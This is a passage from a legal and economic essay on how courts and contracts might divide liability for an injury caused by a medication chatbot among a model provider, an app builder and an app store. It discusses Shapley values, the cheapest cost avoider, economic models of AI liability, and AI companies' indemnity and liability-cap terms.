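An English case fits the weighted version exactly. In *Webb v Barclays Bank* (2001), an employee with a leg weakened by polio tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. Doctors at a hospital trust then carelessly advised her to have the leg amputated. The bank settled her whole claim for GBP 165,953 and sought recourse against the trust. The Court of Appeal attributed GBP 53,945 to the fall alone and GBP 112,008 to the amputation. It left the bank with the whole cost of the fall and divided the cost of the amputation 25% to the bank and 75% to the trust. The bank therefore bore about GBP 81,950 and the trust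 about GBP 84,000. With equal weights, the bank would have borne almost GBP 110,000.

The same method would work if a hospital had mistreated the user after the wrong dose. An American court is less certain to apply it to the wrong dose itself, because the layers in the worked case are parts of an expected loss and the user has only one injury. A court might well call the harm indivisible and assign percentages of responsibility without first dividing the harm by causation.

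### Would it make companies more careful?

Lando and Schweizer compare the Shapley value with the but-for test as ways to encourage care. In their example, two firms can pollute a river. If both do, 100 fish die, and if only one does, 70 die. Each fish is worth one unit of money and avoiding pollution costs each firm 49, so both firms should avoid it.

If both firms pollute, 70 fish would have died without either one's pollution. Under the but-for test each therefore owes only 30, less than the 49 that care costs, so neither has a reason to stop. Under the Shapley value each owes the average of 70 and 30, which is 50, just enough to make care worthwhile. The but-for test also gives neither firm a reason to pollute if the other is careful, since a lone polluter would owe 70, and earlier economists had concluded that the test was therefore good enough. Lando and Schweizer reply that firms may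 get stuck in the outcome where both pollute. They cite an experiment with a similar game in which most people began with the equivalent of polluting and only gradually changed.

Their general result is that the incentives are right if careful companies pay nothing and the careless ones together cover the whole loss. A company can always escape liability by taking care, so it will be careless only if that saves it more than it has to pay. Since the careless companies' payments add up to the whole loss, their combined savings must exceed it. Taking care would then have cost more than it was worth, and a court that set its standards correctly wouldn't have required it.

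The but-for test fails when harms overlap, as with the fish, because the payments fall short of the loss. The failures of P and B instead reinforce each other, and the three but-for amounts add up to 1,560, so the but-for test would give them enough reason to take care. The Shapley value would too, and it has the advantage of collecting only 900.

This result assumes negligence, so it doesn't carry over to the EU directive. Lando and Schweizer also leave open what happens when one company acts after another and knows what the earlier one did. Ferey and Dehez accept that good incentives may then require payments above the total loss. In *Webb*, that could mean charging the bank the full GBP 165,953 and the trust another GBP 112,008. An AI supply chain looks like such a sequence, but Lando and Schweizer treat choices as simultaneous if the later company doesn't know what the earlier one did,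 and B had never seen P's test results. D's choice is harder to treat as simultaneous because D had received two complaints.

### Can anyone know the figures?

Six of the seven figures are hard to establish because they describe events that never happened. The difficulty is partly factual, such as whether the user would have found the app elsewhere, and partly about what "careful" means. In the table, a careful P would have shared its test results. If the law instead required P to correct the errors, and a corrected model would never have given a wrong dose, then B alone, or B with D, would have caused no harm. The shares would then be 450 for P, 390 for B and 60 for D.

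An expert can't choose between these baselines, because the choice depends on what the law required of P. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which also uses the Shapley value, identifies the same gap: nothing defines what the agents left out of a group would have done. Negligence law can fill this gap. Lando and Schweizer give the example of a cricket ground that should have a ten-foot wall but has a nine-foot one. If a ball crosses the wall at twelve feet and hits someone, the missing foot didn't cause the injury, because the ball would have cleared a ten-foot wall too. The proper comparison is with a ten-foot wall, not a world without cricket. Similarly, a court should ask what would have happened if the chatbot had still used P's model but P had not been careless.

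Assigning ordinary fault percentages doesn't avoid these questions. A jury that calls D's causal link "weaker" has made an unstated guess about where else the user might have found the app. D can challenge that guess if it is expressed as a figure.

A more practical worry is the cost of the calculation, which needs a separate figure for every combination of companies. That means seven figures for three companies, 31 for five and 1,023 for ten. Compared with the fault shares, the Shapley value adds EUR 20,000 to P's share and EUR 80,000 to B's, and takes EUR 100,000 off D's. Expert evidence could easily cost EUR 100,000, so the calculation would be a waste of money in a claim worth much less than EUR 900,000. It makes more sense when the same failures have injured many people, since one set of tests can serve all the claims. Dividing liability for injuries that happen in stages is also cheaper,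 because it needs only one figure per wrongdoer.

Ben-Shahar reports a deeper objection from several scholars, that no division of a joint effect is more principled than another. In his example, one fire alone had a 10% chance of destroying a field and another alone had a 20% chance, but together they had a 50% chance. If the owners of the fires split the extra 20 points equally, they pay 40% and 60% of the loss. If each instead answers for the risk their fire added to the other's, 30 and 40 points, they pay about 43% and 57%. Ben-Shahar finds the Shapley value more structured than earlier attempts, but criticises it for ignoring the effect on care. Lando and Schweizer's later work answers much of that criticism, at least for negligence. The four properties defend the Shapley value against the charge of arbitrariness better than intuition does, but a critic who rejects one of them has no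 reason to accept the result.

The Shapley value also depends partly on how many parties are counted. If B is again split into two subsidiaries, and B's part of the harm needed failures by both, then with equal weights P's share falls from 290 to 215 and D's from 80 to 55, while the two halves of B together pay 630 instead of 530. Giving each half of B a weight of one half restores the original shares, but somebody has to notice that the two subsidiaries are really one business.

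### Courts and AI cases

No court appears to have calculated a Shapley value to divide liability for an AI harm. Ferey and Dehez present the logic of *Webb* and their American cases as matching the formula, but they don't suggest that the judges had it in mind.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose measuring each company's causal contribution by how much the probability of harm falls when its relevant decisions are removed. A company is responsible in proportion to that contribution, but only if it could reasonably have foreseen the harm. They judge foreseeability by what a well-informed company in that role should have known, so P couldn't have avoided responsibility by never testing for dosing errors. Responsibility that no company bears falls on institutions, such as certifiers, that could have closed the gap.

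In the worked case, all three companies could have foreseen the harm. If no responsibility is left over for institutions, the rule gives the scaled marginal contributions of about 312, 485 and 104. Like other methods that remove one company at a time, the rule has a weakness when either P or B alone would have been enough to cause the harm. Both of their contributions are then zero, and all the responsibility passes to the institutions. Averaging each company's marginal contribution over the possible groups of companies, as the Shapley value does, would fix this.

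Hu and colleagues treat the contribution as an ideal that evidence can only approximate. One source of evidence is controlled ablation, in which engineers disable or replace one part of a system and compare the results. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applies a similar method to an AI agent's recorded steps. In one example, a customer's message tricks a support agent into issuing a refund. The software keeps the earlier steps fixed, has the agent redo one decision, and runs the remaining steps many times to see how often the refund still happens.

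Shah's tests also show the double counting. He built an artificial case in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. Testing one step at a time made each of the two look almost fully responsible. The Shapley estimate assigned them shares of 0.44 and 0.45, and a harmless third step about zero. The total of 0.909 almost matched the true value of 0.91. On a standard benchmark, the best language models found the responsible step only about 14% of the time when they worked from an agent's transcript alone. Shah's method divides blame among an agent's steps, so a court would still have to match each step to a company, and he has tried it only on artificial cases and simulated tools. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026) uses related techniques to separate a financial agent's monetary losses into those from its own decisions and those from faults in the infrastructure it ran on.

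For the medication chatbot, an expert could take the user's question from the logs and run it 10,000 times in each of several versions of the product. Suppose the original version gives a dangerous dose 300 times. With B's missing check added, the number falls to 20. With P's failure corrected instead, it falls to 120, and with both corrected, to zero. Following Van Velthoven and van Wijck's method for harms of uncertain cause, the expert would then divide each number by the original 300. Twenty out of 300, applied to 900, gives 60 as the potential damage of P and D. The same calculation gives 360 for B and D, and 0 for D alone.

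Chance has little effect at this scale. Twenty dangerous answers in 10,000 runs could plausibly reflect a true rate of 12 to 31 per 10,000, but that would move B's share by no more than about 11. Access is a bigger obstacle, because the expert needs the exact version of the model, which P may have retired. Shah also warns that models running on a provider's servers can give different answers to identical inputs even with randomness turned off. Finally, a replay cannot show what B would have done if it had received P's test results.

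No such test can measure D's role. The three remaining figures depend on whether the user would have found and trusted the app without D's medical listing. The evidence on this is D's download records, the app's availability in other stores and the user's testimony.

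## Placing the cost on whoever could prevent the harm most cheaply

Fault percentages and Shapley values both divide the loss from a past injury according to what each company did. In 1970 Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, proposed choosing who pays so as to minimise the combined cost of future accidents and of preventing them. The law can do this by charging the loss to the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, known as the cheapest cost avoider or least-cost avoider. Ben-Shahar explains that this party then counts as the sole legal cause of the accident, so causation is a result of the cost comparison, not a condition for it. One company may therefore bear the whole 900 even if all three were careless.

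### How it differs from the Hand test

Economists usually describe negligence with a test by the American federal judge Learned Hand. As Weil states it in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, a defendant is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the injury times its size. Suppose a dose check costs 40 a year and removes a 30% yearly chance of an injury costing 900. The check saves 270 a year on average, which is more than it costs, so skipping it is negligent.

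Wright objects in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"* that courts rarely use the formula to decide cases, and that Hand himself mentioned it in only eleven opinions. Hand also doubted that anyone could put figures on its three elements.

The Hand test requires a judge or jury to compare costs and benefits. *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972), the Spanish translation of a Yale Law Journal article, instead has the court ask only which party was in the best position to compare the cost of the accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the answer. That party decides for itself whether a precaution is worthwhile, knowing that it will pay for any accident.

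The cheapest cost avoider can owe money without having been careless. It also bears the cost of accidents that were too expensive to prevent, which the victim would bear under the Hand test.

Calabresi and Hirschoff give the example of a medicine that causes a tiny fraction of patients to lose a leg. A warning doesn't help patients who can't tell whether they are at risk and have no other treatment. The manufacturer can look for a safer drug, or for a test that identifies the vulnerable patients, so it is the cheapest cost avoider. If the manufacturer sold a reliable test and a good substitute existed, the patient might be better placed to decide. Someone who asks a chatbot for a dose is more like a patient without the test, because a warning that the answer may be wrong doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong.

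### The medication chatbot's yearly figures

Suppose an app like B's causes an expected loss of 450 a year, equivalent to a 50% chance of one injury as large as the user's. The next table shows the precautions each company could take.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Loss prevented per app | Net saving with one app |
|---|---|---|---|
| B checks doses against a drug table | 40 | 270 | 230 |
| P corrects the model's dosing errors | 250 for all apps together | 270 | 20 |
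| D checks the documents before listing | 20 | 90 | 70 |

These figures cover every injury the app might cause, including some that a drug table wouldn't catch, such as harmful combinations of medicines, so B's check prevents a smaller share of the loss here than it did for the single wrong dose. The example also assumes that P's correction and B's check catch the same errors, so doing both prevents no more loss than doing one, and that D's check removes a fifth of the remaining loss.

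Under the Hand test, all three companies look careless, because each precaution, considered on its own, costs less than it saves. Under Calabresi's approach, B alone would ultimately bear the whole 900, because its check has by far the largest net saving.

The user would not need to know in advance that B was the right company to sue. Calabresi and Hirschoff would generally let an injured outsider sue either of two companies that were both better placed than the outsider to prevent the harm, and the company that paid could then recover the money from the cheapest cost avoider. They would reject a claim against the wrong company only if the victim could easily have identified the right one and recovery between the companies would be expensive. That exception would be harsh on app users, who usually can't see which model an app runs on.

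#### When many apps use the same model

P pays for its correction once, however many apps use the model, while each builder has to pay for its own check.

| Apps using the model | Separate checks by the builders | One correction by P | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 250 | Builders' checks |
| 6 | 240 | 250 | Builders' checks |
| 7 | 280 | 250 | P's correction |
| 20 | 800 | 250 | P's correction |

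Calabresi and Hirschoff make the same point about safety devices. If a USD 100 device prevents ten equally serious accidents, avoiding each one costs USD 10. A court that compared the full 250 with B's 40 would therefore choose the wrong company whenever the model had seven or more medical apps.

This makes the outcome unstable, because a seventh app would move the whole 900 from B to P even if B's conduct and the user's injury stayed the same. B may also not know how many other medical apps use the model, so it would need P's records to make the argument.

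Courts could avoid counting apps by applying a rule to a whole category of companies. Calabresi and Hirschoff observe that American courts do this with companies that use explosives, holding them liable with almost no exceptions, but let manufacturers argue that a particular user was better placed to avoid the harm. A general rule costs less to apply but sometimes puts liability on the wrong company.

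### The precaution that nobody takes

The main weakness of charging one company is that the others lose their reason to be careful. After B's check, a loss of 180 remains. D's document check would cost 20 and reduce that loss by a fifth, or 36, so it is worth making. But if D never pays for injuries, it would spend 20 and save nothing for itself. For a store with 100 medical apps, the missed net saving is 16 per app, or EUR 1.6 million a year in total.

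*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that liability should fall on the party that can reduce the harm at the lowest cost, but that if several parties can each reduce it, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in prevention. The EU directive can leave D without liability, because D owes nothing under it if D names B in time.

P's correction raises the same problem if it catches errors that B's check misses. Suppose it removes 60% of the remaining 180, or 108 for each app. Across three builders' apps, it would save 324 and cost 250, so P should correct the model even though every builder already checks doses. P would have no direct reason to do this if only the builders were charged. If only P were charged, the builders could drop their checks.

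Benjamin Laufer, a Cornell Tech researcher who models AI supply chains, therefore argues in Fast Company Middle East that looking for the single best-placed company misses the point. He would ask what each company in the chain needs to contribute, and how a rule aimed at one changes what the others do. His objection is persuasive where precautions add to each other, as D's check adds to B's, but it matters less where one precaution makes another redundant.

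### Negligence rules for the other companies

One solution is to make B pay for whatever loss remains but hold P and D liable if they are careless. Suppose D would owe 20% of the loss if it skipped a justified check. With 180 remaining, skipping the check would cost D 36 a year on average, so it would spend 20 on the check. B would then bear the remaining 144. The two precautions and the remaining injuries would cost 204 in total, compared with 220 if only B took care. If D instead owed 20% of the loss whether or not it was careless, the check would save it only about 7, so it would skip the check.

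The drawback of a negligence rule is that the court must again compare costs and benefits, which Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted to avoid. It must also decide how careful to assume the other companies are. If D's check cost 50, it would be justified if B were careless, when it saves 90, but not if B were careful, when it saves 36. D can reasonably expect B to follow the law, so the lower figure seems the better starting point, unless D had reason to know that B wasn't checking doses. The two complaints might have given D such a reason.

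The court also has to choose the right precaution when judging P. With only one app, correcting the model would cost 250 and save nothing if B checked doses, so P would not be negligent for leaving the errors uncorrected. But sending B the test results would have cost almost nothing, and B might then have added the check. P could therefore be negligent for not sending them, even if B could have prevented the harm most cheaply.

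In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan favours negligence liability for general AI models, but would have courts recognise a duty of care for some economic and emotional injuries and adopt a version of the malfunction doctrine from product liability.

### Bargaining between the companies

B could also pay D to check the documents. The check costs D 20 and saves B 36, so both gain from any fee between those amounts. Calabresi defined the cheapest cost avoider in terms of such deals. It is the party that whoever first bore the loss would find it most worthwhile to "bribe" to be more careful.

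If bargaining were free and everyone knew all the facts, companies would agree on the worthwhile precautions no matter whom the law charged first. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, point out that nobody assumes these conditions hold in practice. They therefore suggest that a court that can't identify the cheapest cost avoider should charge the party that can most cheaply persuade that avoider to act.

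That party could be P or D. P could require every medical app that uses its model to check doses, and D could refuse to list apps that don't. If the court charged P in the one-app case, P could make B's check a condition of access, or pay B the 40, instead of spending 250 to correct the model.

Such deals can fail for several reasons, some of which are already present in the worked case.

- Missing information: B can't judge what a check is worth if P hides its test results and D doesn't pass on complaints.
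- Free riding: suppose ten builders use P's model. Its correction would spare them checks costing 400, so they could share the 250 and still save money. But the correction helps everyone, including builders that pay nothing. If four refuse to contribute, the other six would pay at most 240, and the deal collapses.
- Unequal size: a large store with thousands of apps is unlikely to negotiate its standard terms with one small builder.
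- Verification: B may not be able to tell whether D's staff read the documents or merely file them.
- Insolvency: a builder that expects to go bankrupt has little reason to pay for preventing injuries it would never compensate.

The injured user is also absent from these negotiations, so P and B might agree on a cheap arrangement that leaves users with a risk neither company expects to pay for. Liability to the user makes the companies count that risk when they bargain.

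### Economic models of AI liability

Formal models of AI liability usually compare two parties, such as a developer and a doctor, and make different assumptions about what each can do. Their results therefore apply to the model provider and the app builder only if those two have the same roles as the parties in the model.

#### Producers and users

Buiten, de Streel and Peitz (2022), in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability*, argue that autonomous systems move control from owners and users to producers, which may justify making producers more liable. A court applying a fault rule must know the best level of care, but under strict liability it doesn't need to, because the producer weighs the costs itself.

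In theory, strict liability and a fault rule that charges only for the excess risk can lead a producer to take the same care. In one example, the best achievable failure rate is 1%, the actual rate is 5%, and the harm is EUR 1 million. The fault rule awards EUR 800,000, while strict liability awards the full million. Cutting the failure rate reduces the producer's expected payments by the same amount under either rule.

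Liability rules differ in how much they discourage the activity itself. Strict liability makes producers pay even for harm that care couldn't prevent, so a producer might withdraw a useful product if much of the benefit goes to other people. That would be a loss if, as Buiten and colleagues expect, AI is generally safer than the alternative. Strict liability also gives victims no reason to take precautions. Buiten and colleagues mainly compare producers with the owners or users of AI. The model provider and the app builder would probably both count as producers, so the argument supports protecting the user more than it supports holding the provider liable instead of the builder.

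*Optimal Liability Rules for Combined Human-AI Health Care Decisions* (Chopard and Musy, 2025) finds that combining strict liability for the AI's producer with a fault rule for the physician using it leads to efficient care. Making the physician alone fully liable does too. The first arrangement resembles charging B for the remaining loss and holding D to a negligence rule, although D does not use the chatbot's advice as a physician would.

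Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, find that a user who judges the algorithm's accuracy correctly should bear full liability. If the user overrates its accuracy, giving the manufacturer a larger share can help, because it reduces what the manufacturer can gain by exploiting the user's misplaced trust and may lead the user to think harder before following the advice.

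If B is treated as the user of P's model, the result would support holding B liable, unless B overrated the model. That is plausible because P did not disclose its test results. The patient may also overrate the chatbot, but a patient who follows its advice is the victim, and making the patient fully liable would leave them without compensation.

#### Developers and operators

*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) studies harm from false statements by AI systems. It finds that making operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology develops. B's position fits this condition because a drug table gives it a cheap way to monitor answers. The case for holding B liable would be much weaker if no one in B's position could recognise a wrong answer.

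Operators may also check too little because other companies benefit from their work. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each company that deploys AI pays for its own checks, but those checks also produce tools and knowledge that help everyone. In the model, companies check less when they bear less of the harm they cause, and not at all when they bear almost none. Full liability isn't always best, though. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans models a bank that gets early access to an AI tool so it can repair its software before attackers find the flaws, and partial liability for the bank can be the best rule.

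#### One provider and many builders

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) most closely matches the relationship between the model provider and the app builder. In its setup, one provider decides how much to spend on making its model safer, then negotiates an access fee with each of several competing builders. The builders may add their own safety training before they compete for customers. Only the builders pay for accidents, but the provider can charge them higher fees for a safer model.

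The provider gains more from investing in safety as the number of builders grows, because one investment helps all of them. With enough builders, it may invest so much that they don't need to add any safety measures of their own. But it may still invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit. The builders together would pay for more safety, but each negotiates fees with the provider separately, and those negotiations don't lead to the extra investment.

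This could happen in the medication example. P's correction would spare each builder a check costing 40. If P and each builder split that saving equally, P could raise its fee by 20 per builder. Seven builders would bring in only 140, so P would not spend 250 on the correction until it had 13 builders, bringing in 260. With seven to twelve builders, the correction would save more than it cost, but P would not make it.

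Tsoy also finds that making the provider directly liable leads to a similar outcome, with higher access fees as the main difference. Changing who is legally liable may therefore matter less than expected when the two companies can adjust their prices. The model assumes identical builders and covers ordinary errors, not catastrophes. Its welfare measure leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers, so an investment that looks excessive for the industry may still be right for patients.

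#### Rules aimed at only one company

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that creates a general AI system and bargains over revenue with a specialist that adapts it. In this model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, because the creator may do less safety work when the specialist has to do more.

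In Tsoy's model, by contrast, a minimum standard for builders never lowers the provider's investment, although a strict one may make AI unprofitable. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues using a simpler account of safety costs and leaving out competition between builders and the details of bargaining. Both results concern safety standards, not damages, and neither settles whether making only B pay damages would make P less careful. But they give reason to doubt that a rule for one company leaves the others' behaviour unchanged.

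### Information, control and the ability to update

The cost of a precaution matters only if a company knows the precaution is needed and can take it. The next table compares the companies on both points.

| | P | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Test results; errors that recur across many apps | The app's purpose and design; probably its users' conversations | Complaints; how the app compares with others in the store |
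| Control | Training and the model's default warnings | The dose check, the displayed warnings and the audience | Listing, category and removal |
| Ability to update | Can correct a model on its own servers for every app at once | Can add a check or switch models | Can remove the app but not repair it |

According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), no single company in the chain fully understands how the system works. Users know best what they want the system to do, but may not know about limitations that a company further up the chain has already found. B could take the cheapest precaution, while P had the evidence that it was needed. Calabresi and Hirschoff recognise that the party best able to assess a risk isn't always the one best able to act on it, and would weigh the two advantages against each other.

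Some recent proposals give more weight to control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests dividing an AI system into layers, from computing power to records of its behaviour, and making whoever controls the failed layer liable. This could produce a different result from the cheapest cost avoider test. If the wrong dose began as an error in P's model, a layer rule would make P liable, even though B could have caught the error for 40. But B also failed in its own layer, so the rule would still need a way to divide the loss. *Delegation Rights* (2026) uses a broader principle for AI agents, based on who could best prevent, monitor or control the risk, and gives the agent's provider, the host platform and the account holder separate responsibilities.

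Companies also control the records that a court will use. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) finds, in a model, that the best liability rule depends on what the available record shows. Developers can design that record as well as the system's recommendations, so B might keep few logs to protect itself. One response, which Ben-Shahar credits to Porat and Stein, is to charge a company for uncertainty that it created or could best have prevented. B would then have a reason to log the model's raw answer even if the log might show that B was at fault.

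### Should the model provider pay by default?

P can't be expected to prevent every error, but there are good reasons to let the user collect from P first and leave P to seek recourse. P can correct an error for every app at once, and may be the only company that sees the same error in several of them. P also often has the most money. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) proposes looking at both the ability to prevent harm and the resources to remedy it. If blame were the main test, companies might try to escape liability by pointing to the agent's autonomy.

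Evidence on prevention costs partly supports making the model provider pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic studies tend to identify developers as the cheapest cost avoiders. An operator can do less to prevent harm as models become more autonomous, or as the developer knows more that the operator doesn't. But that paper is about disasters from advanced AI, whereas a dose check is an ordinary precaution that the app builder can take without understanding the model.

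*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) proposes dividing responsibility by the source of the problem. Developers would be liable for data problems that exist before deployment. If a deployed system keeps learning from user data, the developer and the deployer would be jointly liable for the resulting risks, because both are needed to correct them. This rule would suit a case where the model provider and the app builder could reduce a chatbot's bad answers only by working together.

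The strongest argument against making P pay by default is that specialised users may know the risks better. A Cato Institute commentary gives the example of a securities firm using a general AI model. The firm has a compliance team and knows the rules, so it is more likely than the model's developer to prevent a violation cheaply. B is in a similar position because it chose to offer medical advice and decided who would use the model and for what.

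Charging P can also lead to expensive precautions. If P bore the full loss from a single app and couldn't require B to check doses, P would spend 250 to prevent a loss of 270. B could prevent the same loss for 40, so society would waste 210. Most of that waste could be avoided if P could set conditions or recover its losses from careless builders.

P would probably pass some of the cost to its customers. If it charged every builder the same, those that checked doses would help pay for those that didn't, and B would gain nothing by being careful. Fees based on risk would work better, but P would need reliable information about each app's safeguards.

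Higher costs could also drive smaller model providers out of the market. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* notes that some scholars expect natural monopolies in the industry anyway, which weakens this objection but doesn't help small providers that could have survived. Calabresi and Hirschoff discuss a similar risk for drug makers and prefer public subsidies to denying liability.

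The case for making P pay first is therefore strongest when P runs the model on its own servers, the same error affects many apps and P can recover the money from careless builders. It is weakest when P has released the model for anyone to download, because P then can't correct the copies already in use, may not know who is using them and collects no fees from which to pay for injuries. For open models adapted to a particular purpose, *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* would place liability first on the company that adapted them, which in the worked case would be B.

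## Moving the cost by contract

Companies in an AI supply chain can agree in advance who will bear the cost of a harm. Between themselves, that agreement usually overrides the way a court would divide liability by fault, causation or cost of prevention. It doesn't reduce what the injured user can claim, because the user never agreed to it.

Two contracts matter in the worked case, one between P and B and one between B and D. P and D probably have no contract, because the model reaches the store only as part of B's app. Each can therefore shift its cost by contract only to B, and claims between P and D follow the ordinary law on recourse.

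### Rules on use

Model providers restrict what builders may do with their models, and a builder that breaks these rules often has to cover the provider's losses.

Google's rules have been among the strictest. In May 2024, its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred builders from using the model to provide medical advice, or in any way that needed approval from a medical device regulator. Those terms add to Google's general API terms (2021), which rule out any activity where a failure could lead to death or injury. B would have breached such rules from the day it launched the chatbot.

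OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, are less clear. They state that the services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, but they don't expressly forbid that use. They also cover ChatGPT for Healthcare, whose users must exercise their own professional judgment about patients. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers to bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations", which might include a default warning like the one B removed.

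Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers to assess whether the model's answers suit their purpose and whether a person should review them first, so checking doses is B's job. Customers must also warn their own users to check factual statements independently. B probably broke this rule, unless it gave the warning somewhere else.

A ban on medical uses protects P less if P never enforced it. Google reserves the right to monitor how builders use its APIs. If P had the same right and collected B's fees for a year while its servers received questions about doses, a court might give the ban little weight when assessing P's fault.

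### Disclaimers and caps

A disclaimer denies any promise about a product's quality. Anthropic supplies its models "as is" and doesn't promise accurate answers. OpenAI promises only that its services will broadly match their documentation. Under either set of terms, B could not sue P for breach of contract merely because the model gave a wrong dose. B would have a better claim if P used OpenAI's wording and its documentation described the model as reliable on doses.

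A cap limits how much one company can recover from the other. Anthropic and OpenAI set it at the fees the customer paid over twelve months, and Google sets it at six months' fees in its general API terms. OpenAI replaced its May 2025 agreement on 1 January 2026. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, a website that archives such terms, the new version keeps the twelve-month cap.

Distribution platforms set much lower limits. Apple caps its total liability to an app's developer at USD 50, except where the law requires more in cases of personal injury. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), which apply when OpenAI lists other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, set the limit at USD 100. Google (2024) sets no fixed limit in its Play store agreement, but it excludes indirect losses.

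The exceptions to a cap can matter more than its amount. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Under a cap like that, B could argue that P was grossly negligent because P had test results showing dosing errors and didn't send them. Anthropic's cap has no such exception, although it applies only as far as the law allows.

### Indemnities

The model providers' own promises mostly concern intellectual property. If a third party sues a paying customer, claiming that the model's training data or output infringes its rights, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay the judgment. OpenAI makes a similar promise to API customers. Google Cloud also covers claims about both training data and output, and its list of covered services includes Gemini models supplied through its Vertex AI platform.

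These promises have many exceptions. Under its service terms, OpenAI won't cover a copyright claim over output if the customer:

- knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe;
- disabled or ignored OpenAI's safety features;
- changed the output or combined it with another company's product;
- had no right to use the material it put in.

The promise also leaves out trademark claims and content from third parties. The exception for combined products could seriously affect app builders, because an app almost always combines the model with something else.

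None of these indemnities would cover the wrong dose. If the chatbot had copied a publisher's drug guide and the publisher had won EUR 900,000 from B, P might have owed B the whole amount under terms like Anthropic's, which exempt indemnities from the liability cap. The cap in P's terms would limit what B could recover for an injury of the same size. One justification for covering copyright is that only the provider knows what it trained the model on. That reasoning would also support an indemnity for dosing errors that P had found and B couldn't have known about, but the standard terms don't offer one.

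In the other direction, builders promise to cover providers and platforms for a wider range of claims. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement makes the customer pay for any third-party claim related to the customer's application, with no exception for OpenAI's own carelessness. Anthropic's customers must cover claims related to data that they or their users put in, or to breaches of its usage policy. A user's question about a dose is data the user put in, so P could argue that Anthropic's wording covers the injury even if B followed the usage policy. B would reply that the claim was about the model's answer, not the user's question.

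Apple requires developers to cover claims by end users about their apps. A separate clause covers losses from any app whose errors could lead to death or injury, which seems to include most apps that recommend doses. Google's indemnity for the Play store applies if the developer breaks the agreement or the law, or if the app violates someone's rights. Since February 2024, the indemnity has excluded losses to the extent that Google's negligence, wilful misconduct or breach caused them, according to Google's *Summary of Changes*.

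| Terms | What the builder covers | What the other company covers | Cap on the other company's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model | Claims about inputs and misuse | Intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees |
| OpenAI, model (2025) | Any claim related to the app | Intellectual property claims | 12 months' fees |
| Google, general API terms | Misuse, violations and content | Nothing | 6 months' fees |
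| Apple, store | User claims and much else | Nothing in its indemnity clause | USD 50 |
| Google, Play store | Violations, except for Google's own negligence | Nothing | No fixed sum |
| OpenAI, apps in ChatGPT | Any claim related to the app | Nothing | USD 100 |

### Defence, notice and evidence

An indemnity often includes a duty to defend, which means paying for the lawyers as well as any judgment. The company with that duty normally controls the case. Under Anthropic's terms, that company chooses the lawyers, the strategy and the settlement, but the protected company can reasonably refuse a settlement that requires it to admit wrongdoing.

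This can create a conflict of interest. Suppose B must defend P, but its indemnity excludes harm caused by P's own breaches. B's lawyers would then be defending P against the user, even though B would save money if P were found at fault. P would want separate lawyers, or at least an agreement that B will not dispute the indemnity later.

A company seeking an indemnity has to report the claim promptly. Anthropic's terms release the indemnifying company if late notice seriously harms the defence. P should therefore notify B as soon as the user's claim arrives, even if P expects the court to dismiss it.

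Evidence can be lost under ordinary contract terms. OpenAI deletes a customer's content within thirty days after the agreement ends, unless the law requires it to keep the data or the customer has agreed otherwise. If P had the same rule and B closed its account after the injury, P's record of the model's raw answer could be gone within a month. B should ask P to preserve that record before closing the account.

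Providers also ask for more information than they promise to give. Anthropic's customers must answer reasonable questions about whether they comply with its usage policy, but the terms don't require Anthropic to send them test results. For high-risk systems in the EU, the written agreement that Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires should help fill that gap from 2028.

B might also have to argue about the same injury in several places. The user would sue in an ordinary court, but Anthropic's terms send disputes with European customers to an arbitrator in Dublin, and Google's Play agreement generally sends disputes to courts in Santa Clara County, California. An arbitrator not bound by the first court's percentages could assess P's fault differently, leaving B paying more than its share under either decision.

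### The contracts applied to the 900

Based on fault, P owes 270, B owes 450 and D owes 180. If B has promised to indemnify P and D without exception, it bears the full 900. The next table shows how much the exceptions change that.

| Terms of the indemnity | P | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| B gave no indemnity | 270 | 450 | 180 |
| B covers P and D in full | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| B covers P in full, but not D's own negligence | 0 | 720 | 180 |
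| B covers neither company's own negligence | 270 | 450 | 180 |

Here, an indemnity that excludes the protected company's own negligence has the same effect as no indemnity, because the 270 and 180 come from P's and D's own carelessness. It would still help a company that was liable without being careless, such as a platform held liable as the importer under the EU directive.

B may have some protection even without a written exception. American courts are often reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the protected company's own negligence unless the wording is clear. Under terms like Anthropic's, B could also rely on the exclusion for harm arising from the protected company's "violations of law", so if P broke the AI Act by withholding its test results from B, that breach would affect who bears the cost.

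#### When only a cap applies

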